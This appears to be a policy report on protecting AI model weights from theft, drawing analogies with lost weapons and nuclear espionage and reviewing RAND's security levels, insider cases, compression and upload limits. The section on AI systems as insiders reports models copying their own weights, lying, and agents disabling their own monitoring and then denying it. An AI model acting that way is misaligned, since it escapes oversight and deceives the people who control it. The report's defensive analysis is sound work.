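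Copying helps the custodian in one respect, because a developer can delete nine of its ten copies of an old model, leaving fewer to steal, and still have the model. An army that destroys a surplus missile has one missile fewer, which is partly why governments often refuse to do it. Deletion works only for copies that nobody is using, but it costs almost nothing.

### One leak is complete

In its 2004 report on shoulder-fired missiles, GAO cited intelligence estimates that about 1 percent of the world's 500,000 to 750,000 such missiles were outside government control. Those 5,000 to 7,500 missiles were a danger to airliners, but terrorists could not fire the other 99 percent, so governments that kept most of their missiles secure prevented most of the harm the weapons could have done.

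Securing 99 percent of a model's copies achieves much less than securing 99 percent of a missile stockpile, because a single leak is enough for the developer to lose control of the model completely. Suppose a developer holds its weights at ten sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a year. (The 1 percent is an assumption, as nobody has measured the real rate.) Over three years there are 30 chances for a leak, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If the ten sites were missile depots with the same risk, and a leak emptied the whole depot, the army could expect to lose about 3 percent of its missiles over the same period.

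The result depends heavily on the assumed rate and on the number of sites:

| Yearly chance of a leak at each site | Three sites, over three years | Ten sites, over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 percent | 37 percent | 79 percent |

These figures assume that the sites leak independently, which is unlikely. Sites often run the same software, so one flaw could open all of them. If a shared flaw were the only danger, and had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a leak, the three-year risk would be about 3 percent instead of 26. The developer would lose all ten copies at once, but that is hardly worse than losing one. For missiles, simultaneous losses are the worst case, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

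However, shared weaknesses, such as an administrator who can reach every site, usually add to each site's own risks. If the chance of a leak through that person were 5 percent a year, the chance of a leak from ten sites over three years would rise from 26 to about 37 percent. The calculation also treats leaks as accidents, but a determined thief will look for the weakest site and may learn from a failed attempt at one site how to get into another.

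### Few sites, large files and scarce chips

One difference between weights and missiles that favours the defender is that a developer decides where its weights are kept, whereas Iraq's munitions lay at hundreds of sites that the invading army had not chosen and could not guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that a developer can keep weights on a limited set of secured servers and off staff laptops. In the hypothetical example, going from ten sites to three cuts the risk by about two-thirds. However, customer demand gives developers a reason to keep weights at more sites.

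The size of the files also helps the defender. Large transfers are easier to notice, and a thief whose connection drops after a tenth of a weights file does not have a working model, whereas a thief who gets away with one missile out of ten has a working missile. A defender who notices the transfer halfway through can therefore still prevent the loss, unless the thief is carrying the file out on a drive.

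The need for chips is a weaker protection than it may seem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. For the $12,200 that the Americans paid for each Somali missile, an attacker could make about 265 attempts with GLM-5.2.

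Those are list prices from companies that already own the chips, and neither model finished the attack. GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model for the first 11 steps and then stalled. A thief with secret weights would also have to find machines to run them on without attracting attention. Still, the prices suggest that a shortage of chips limits how many operations a thief can run at once more than it prevents the thief from running any. Missile launchers are also reusable and harder to get than the missiles, but chips, unlike launchers, can be rented by the hour.

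### How long does a stolen model keep its edge?

Once an open-weight model is as good as a stolen one, the thief has little that other people cannot download. The time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long the thief's advantage lasts.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and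 Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

These lags slightly understate how far behind the open models usually are, because the gap is smallest on the day a new open model comes out. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. No open-weight model had yet matched the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Most other measures give a longer gap. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, which means that the best closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private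 ones. One plausible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. If so, the shorter estimates overstate the ability of open models.

Hacking ability matters more here than average ability, because it is one of the main reasons to fear theft. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, found that model about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the hacking gap for its successor, GLM-5.3.

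A reasonable estimate of the gap for a released model is therefore three to ten months, counted from its release. How long a thief keeps an advantage depends as much on the date of the theft as on the gap. If the gap is six months, a thief who copies a model three months after its release has three months of advantage left, while one who copies it three months before release has nine. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the thefts that matter most could involve unreleased models. A thief with lasting access to a developer's systems could take each new model as it appeared and keep the advantage.

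The estimate also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, or governments stopped them, stolen weights would stay ahead of published models for longer.

### What a few months are worth

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated hacking tools on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar skills and that attackers could get past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but CAISI and Epoch AI have also found that GLM models are strong at hacking.

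If someone had stolen Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, attackers could have spent the same five months looking for the same flaws. Defenders would have lost their head start, even though the model's abilities became widely available soon afterwards.

As the RAND researcher Sella Nevo pointed out, a stolen model can still do harm after newer ones overtake it. A weights file does not wear out, whereas an old missile may fail because its battery is dead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. GLM-5.3 could do this despite being months behind the frontier, because its usefulness depended on how well defended the target was, not on which model was best. When a stolen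 model becomes obsolete, the thief loses an advantage over other people with AI models, but the public is safer only if defences have improved in the meantime.

### Stolen secrets as a better comparison

Stealing model weights is in one important way more like nuclear espionage than like stealing a weapon, because Soviet spies copied information and left the original in place. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, could not have detected the theft by checking for missing items. British and American investigators identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy in 1949 by decrypting Soviet cables, about four years after he had passed on some of the project's most important secrets.

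According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Two spies each delivered the design, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not an American trick, and they copied it for their first bomb.

The thefts probably sped up the Soviet programme, but the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without them. It gained time, as the thief of a model would, and even a little time may have mattered strategically.

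The design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's supply, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. Its own poorer ore was good enough to make plutonium, so the stolen plutonium design made the allies' control of uranium less effective. Stolen weights could similarly help a government that is short of chips, since training a frontier model takes far more chips than running a few copies.

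The comparison breaks down after the theft, because Soviet engineers still needed reactors, factories and years of work to turn the documents into a weapon, while someone who steals a model needs only some servers to run it. In that sense weights combine the worst features of the two older cases, because a thief can copy them like a document and use them almost as readily as a missile.

The closest modern equivalent of a bomb design is a developer's know-how, its methods for making better models with less computing. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the requirement to an eighth. They argue that a thief who steals know-how, rather than the weights of one finished model, gains a "generative advantage" that can improve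 every model the thief trains afterwards.

Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, which are large and sit on servers. A valuable idea can fit into a few sentences. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

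Whether it is worse to lose the weights or the training methods depends on the thief. A government with its own chips and researchers may gain more from the methods, so nuclear espionage is the better comparison in that case. A criminal group that could never train a frontier model has little use for the methods but could use the weights at once, much as an armed group can use a missile it could never have built. The two losses also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

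### Does a focus on weights misplace the risk?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object to focusing controls on weights. They wrote about limits on publishing and exporting weights, but much of their argument also applies to theft. They call the case for such limits "unsubstantiated" because outsiders can extract training data, and even copy a model's behaviour, from its answers alone. They also consider fears about AI-designed biological or nuclear weapons hypothetical. In their view, the more immediate danger is that armed forces use commercial models, trained on people's personal data, to watch people and choose targets.

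The point about copying through answers is partly right, because such copying can substitute for theft, but it is apparently slower. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the hacking abilities of GLM-5.1. But if a model's answers were as useful as its weights, open-weight developers could catch up almost as soon as a new model came out. They have remained months behind, despite the alleged large-scale distillation.

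The evidence on danger has also changed since 2024, because models can now build working exploits. The case for delaying misuse therefore no longer depends only on hypothetical weapons, whatever one thinks of the fears about biological ones.

The argument about military use is stronger, because securing weights does not stop a government from buying access to a model and using it badly. The weapons record supports Khlaaf and colleagues here, since governments that supplied missiles on purpose probably armed more insurgents and terrorists than theft did. This is a good reason not to treat weight security as a complete policy, but a weaker reason to neglect it. If the danger is personal data inside models, theft makes it worse, because the thief can search a stolen copy for that data unsupervised.

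## Who could take AI model weights, and by what routes?

A developer deciding how to protect its weights needs to know who might take them and how. RAND's 2024 study covers both in detail for hackers, spies and disloyal staff. It gives less detail on two routes behind some of the largest losses of weapons: the collapse of the custodian and deliberate transfer.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND grades attackers by the size of the operation they can mount, which it calls operational capacity (OC).

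| Level | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
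| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Insiders are at the same level as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider has much less money and expertise than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights.

A state can also combine levels by paying an insider. Peter Williams's contracts with a Russian broker were worth up to $4 million, well within an OC4 budget, and he had access to a network with no internet connection.

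RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

### The 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories (the number of vectors is in brackets):

- running unauthorised code (4)
- using stolen or guessed passwords and other credentials (4)
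- undermining the system that controls access (4)
- going around that system, for example to a less secure copy (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- reaching protected data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps (3)
- getting physical access to equipment (7)
- attacking through suppliers (3)
- human intelligence, which includes bribing, threatening or planting staff (5)

RAND included most of the vectors on its list because someone has used them in a real attack. It included some others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, and a few because several experts vouched for them without public evidence.

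For each vector, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed. Success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily taking them. The imagined target was an average technology company with basic protection, so the scores probably overstate the danger to a well-defended developer.

The scores may understate the danger from a persistent attacker, because each covers only one operation. A state that makes ten independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND also warns that public evidence misses many advanced attacks, because the most capable attackers often go undiscovered for years.

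The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence operations, areas where the record of lost and stolen weapons has most to add. They agreed that insiders are a serious danger, and the thefts by Leonid Smirnov, Andrew Amarillas and Williams support that view.

### Insiders at AI companies

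The clearest case of an insider stealing AI secrets is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors described the material as information about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, not as weights.

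In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice cited his application to a talent programme, in which he wrote that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that his conduct would.

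Ding's theft convictions stand, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding got the pages out of one of the world's leading technology companies, and he still worked there in December 2023, 19 months after he started taking them.

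Weights would have been much harder to take the same way because they are so much larger. At 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth the size of a two-terabyte model. An insider might overcome this difficulty by using a portable drive, as Williams did.

An OpenAI engineer who joined the company in July 2025 is accused of bugging an executive conference room. Staff found an audio recorder behind the room's television on 30 September 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera, but that footage from elsewhere in the office showed him nearby about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI reported no sign that he had taken weights,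 source code or customer data.

He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers say the family had already planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he bought their original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

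A microphone could record people discussing training methods or who has access to the weights, though it can't pick up the weights file itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat such surveillance as a major threat to a developer's know-how, but as only one step in a much more complicated operation to take the weights.

### Break-ins from outside

A burglar has to get past an armoury's own fences and locks, but a hacker can also enter a company through one of its suppliers, as Russian intelligence did through SolarWinds.

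Cathedral, the security startup, used this route against Anthropic. Abdullahi reported in October 2026 that the startup's AI agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not exposed weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

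Both companies had a commercial interest in their version of events. Even on Anthropic's account, outsiders got into its business systems, and internal messages could help an intruder work out whom to target next. By RAND's definition, that could count as a successful step towards the weights. But nobody has shown that the intruders could have gone from those systems to the weights.

OpenAI had a similar breach in 2023, when someone got into its internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article argues that unreleased models are the most valuable target for a state, partly because they could help the state build its own next models.

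### Capture of a data centre

The Islamic State captured weapons from the Iraqi army. The equivalent for model weights would be an armed group or a foreign army taking over a data centre. RAND's list of attack routes includes both an armed break-in and a military takeover.

Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attackers didn't capture any of these sites, and destroying a server interrupts its service without giving the attacker the weights.

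The greater danger may come after a site is damaged, if staff have to abandon it and leave its drives behind. Looters in Iraq took most of what they wanted from undefended depots. Whether anyone could use captured drives would depend on how well the developer had encrypted them.

A government that wanted weights from a data centre on its own territory could send in the police or pressure local staff. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is working in secret, but it warns that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services are used to acting against targets at home. This matters more now that American developers are expanding abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi.

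### Collapse of the company

Albania, Iraq and Libya lost control of their weapons depots when the guards went home. An AI company could lose the people who guard its weights through bankruptcy, a takeover or a mass departure of staff, and none of RAND's 38 attack vectors covers these events.

OpenAI came close to a mass departure in November 2023, when more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board reinstated him within days, and the mass departure did not happen. It is unclear who would have guarded the weights if it had. Microsoft already hosted OpenAI's models and might have taken over, much as Russia took over the Soviet warheads.

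Weights could also change hands through bankruptcy, because a court may treat them as property to sell to repay the company's creditors. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets sold. A bankrupt developer's weights might be its most valuable asset, and the best offer could come from a buyer with poor security.

The collapse of a company would be much less chaotic than the fall of a government, since the police and courts would keep working. The more likely danger is gradual neglect, in which security staff might leave for other jobs and nobody might cancel former engineers' access. The companies most likely to fail are probably small ones whose models are well behind the frontier, which limits the harm.

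A failing developer can delete its weights in minutes, though its creditors would probably object. Iraq's army could not destroy its weapons that quickly. The Soviet case suggests deciding in advance who would take over the weights and keep paying the people who guard them.

### Copies that developers hand over

Governments gave away many of the missiles that later reached insurgents and terrorists. Similarly, both known leaks of leading models came from outsiders the developer had given access to. Outsiders with access to weights today include cloud companies and customers that run a model on their own machines. RAND counts these customers' systems among the five environments where weights need protection.

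Governments also receive model weights. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks. These networks are separate from the public internet, so a model has to run on approved machines inside them and not on the developer's ordinary servers. These machines are probably better guarded than most companies' computers, but the NSA and the CIA both lost hacking tools that they had strong reasons to protect.

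Once a developer has published its weights, RAND points out, there is no value in securing the remaining copies.

### AI systems as insiders

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with limited supervision, might help to steal their own weights. The weapons record offers little guidance on this risk because no weapon has ever taken part in its own theft. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat agents as possible insiders, because an agent with authorised access can do harm whether or not anyone intends it.

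In tests, models have tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another machine. Others have secretly gained extra access, lied about their actions or tried to switch off oversight. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave this way in real use.

Some incidents have happened outside tests. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, Information Age reported.

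Four days after the Fortune count, OpenAI described two cases more relevant to weight security. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

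These accounts do not describe an agent taking weights, but an agent that weakens monitoring for harmless reasons could still make it easier for someone else to steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe another way an agent could accidentally cause a loss. A coding assistant that can read most of a company's code may show restricted material to staff not cleared to see it.

Agents also weaken the two-person rule, which works because the second person is probably honest even if the first is not. Two copies of the same model have the same weights, so they may fail in the same way. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving and they always acted alike, the chance of both misbehaving would also be one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million it would be if they acted independently.

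### AI tools for ordinary attackers

Thieves have always been able to buy better tools, but AI models can now also supply some of the expertise that separates RAND's lower attacker levels from the higher ones. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, AI companies' own security analyses indicated that state-linked groups and other malicious users were using AI tools in cyber operations.

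The strongest evidence of what the newest models can do comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026. The two OpenAI models attacked a hardened, simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both broke into it without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

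GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt, so an amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for five attempts. RAND's experts made their estimates in 2024, before models could do this, so their scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably too low now for many kinds of hacking.

The tests were easier than a real theft in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop ordinary customers from using the models for attacks. A developer's weights should be better protected than a typical company network. Defenders can use the same models, and OpenAI said its own models had helped it work out who had planted the recorder in its conference room.

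The safeguards may not keep this ability from attackers for long. If the gap of four to seven months that AISI found in mid-2026 holds, then in the first half of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as these two and remove its refusals. This would help amateurs and criminals more than the most capable states, which already employ skilled hackers and can recruit insiders.

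## Which safeguards keep weights from leaving, and how good are they now?

RAND pairs its five levels of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given level should be able to stop attackers at the matching level and must keep all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic company security |
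| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Reliable password and email protection; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems; first tests by mock attackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how much data can leave; encryption of weights in use; four layers |
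| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

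The levels are also based on what attackers could do in 2024. Amateurs can now get expert hacking help from AI models, so measures that met SL2 in 2024 may not stop them.

### The main measures and the failures they answer

Keeping fewer copies of the weights at fewer sites addresses the failure in Iraq, where munitions lay in so many places that troops could guard only a small share. This is probably the cheapest measure on the list, but a thief could still steal the weights from one forgotten backup on a less secure system.

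Reducing the number of people with access to the weights addresses a failure at the CIA's hacking unit, which did not limit which tools each person could reach. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 63 percent with 1,000 people and 3 percent with 30. But the 30 would probably include senior staff like Peter Williams, the executive who sold his company's exploits to a Russian broker.

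Two-person approval would have made theft harder for both Williams and Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who took uranium whenever his colleagues left the room. Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Rotating the pairs also helps, because a thief like Andrew Amarillas, who recruited other Marines, would have to recruit many more people.

Hardened interfaces let staff run or study a model without being able to read the whole weight file. Lost and stolen weapons provide no evidence about this safeguard, because a soldier can't fire a missile without holding it. According to RAND, most work on a model does not require full access to the weights, so a developer can restrict copying without stopping much of that work.

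Williams carried code out of an isolated network on a portable drive, so isolation has to be combined with a ban on such drives and thorough searches at the exits. American missile stores often lacked thorough exit searches.

Outside testing can uncover weaknesses that a custodian has missed or tolerated, as GAO's audits of missile stores did. At SL4, RAND recommends that testers with experience with intelligence agencies repeatedly try to take the weights, by both automated and manual means.

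The history of lost and stolen weapons offers little guidance on some of the more technical measures, such as shielding computers so that nobody can pick up their radio emissions. It is more useful as a warning about sharing weights with partners. If a developer at SL4 gives a copy of a model to a customer at SL2, that model has only SL2 protection.

### The SL5 standard and what it would cost researchers

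In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force make the first detailed attempt to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into requirements. The task force is a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse the result. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

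The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet. It can link several sites through lines that are each encrypted by two devices from different suppliers, in case one device has a flaw. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives.

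The rooms resemble those that governments use for secret intelligence. They have shielded walls, no wireless devices and double doors that stop one person from following another in. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

These rules would slow research in several ways:

- Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code needs testing and signing first.
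- Training one model across several sites might become impossible. The authors suggest, speculatively, that some training could work if staff carried updates between sites on drives once a day.
- The network has no public connection, so a developer could not sell access to a model from inside it.

Thiergart and colleagues accept the last restriction because they have in mind a developer that uses AI to do most of its AI research. They expect such a model to be worth more for internal use than for serving customers. The AI's experiments would run in confined systems outside the enclaves to keep research moving.

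Some of the standard's requirements depend on technology that does not yet exist. The standard requires chips that protect weights from physical attack and even from the chips' host computers, but current commercial chips do not meet this requirement. It also requires reliable ways to detect data designed to corrupt a model, which researchers have not yet developed.

The authors also don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. US state privacy laws may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. A company's own security chief would certify that its buildings meet the standard, and the authors question how much assurance that provides.

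### How upload limits buy time

An upload limit works because weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. At 1 megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to upload, or about 2.3 days if the thief first compresses it tenfold.

Exceeding the loss limit at Smirnov's plant only triggered an investigation, whereas a hardware limit physically prevents data from leaving any faster. A patient thief can stay below either limit, so an upload limit delays a theft without ruling it out. During the delay, the developer has time to notice the theft, and newer models may overtake the one being stolen. To make the compressed file take a year to upload, the developer would have to limit all outgoing data to about 6 kilobytes, or roughly 1,000 words, a second.

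That might be enough for a research enclave but is far too little for a popular product. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out about 3 terabytes daily. A thief who could use all the capacity allowed by a limit that high could take the whole uncompressed two-terabyte file in 16 hours.

This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about upload limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Those views are compatible if one group was thinking of research systems and the other of commercial ones.

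Developers can set a tighter limit if they compress the model's answers. They can also generate images and video on separate machines, since half an hour of video contains about 37,500 times as much data as ten pages of text. The limit has to cover all sites together, because a thief with access to ten sites could take a tenth of the file from each.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits of this kind. It has not published the rate.

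### How far can a thief compress the weights?

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small a thief could make a model's weight file. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed versions have to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further, even if this badly damages the model, and repair it later with more training.

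The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, retrained them and evaluated them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
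| 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The original models use 16 bits per weight. The paper calls the best result, in the table's first row, 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The larger model lost much more ability at a similar size, but it got only a twentieth as much retraining.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might be compressed 160-fold. They based that figure only on how closely the compressed weights resemble the originals and did not test whether the model still worked. Tenfold compression is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, though nobody has shown publicly how it would affect a frontier model. Many developers already run their models at a half or a quarter of full size, so a thief would start with a smaller file but could compress it less.

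The researchers also modelled a theft of weights through the answers a service sends its users. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, a thief with 200,000 accounts who could use a tenth of the data those accounts received, and a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. With ten pages of text per account, they calculated that stealing the full file would take about 6,000 days, while stealing a file compressed 32-fold would take 188. Compression therefore raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

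Those numbers show how much compression could matter, but they are not a forecast. The detection rate is a guess and is assumed to stay the same however fast the thief works. The assumed compression is also about three times stronger than the level at which the seven-billion-weight model lost almost a third of its score.

Researchers retrained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Limiting what data can leave looks more promising than changing the weights.

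### Checking that the answers are genuine

If a busy service cannot tighten its upload limit enough, it can try to reduce how much of the permitted traffic a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking that the answers leaving a server are the ones the model would have given.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should give almost the same answer every time. In the proposed system, a gateway records the prompt, the answer and the seed. A separate, trusted computer then checks a random sample of these records by working out which tokens the model should have chosen. If a thief has altered an answer to carry other data, some of its tokens will look wrong.

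The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently between runs. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could legitimately have differed. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to stay within that variation. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than producing it, because the computer can examine all the tokens at once.

The team tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts. On the largest, with 30 billion weights, the check left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. In the earlier example, stealing the compressed two-terabyte file would take about 460 days instead of 2.3. By then, open-weight models would probably have caught up with the stolen one.

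How practical this is depends on how often it raises false alarms, and the paper gives two different rates. The abstract gives a rate equivalent to 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. On a billion tokens a day, the first rate would produce 10 million false alarms and the second 100,000.

The scheme also assumes that the thief controls the server running the model but not the checking computer or the records. It does not cover stolen drives or signals that leak from the hardware in other ways. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that chosen prompts might create more variation for a thief to exploit. They present the check as one of several safeguards, and it would make most sense alongside an upload limit.

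### What developers promise

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

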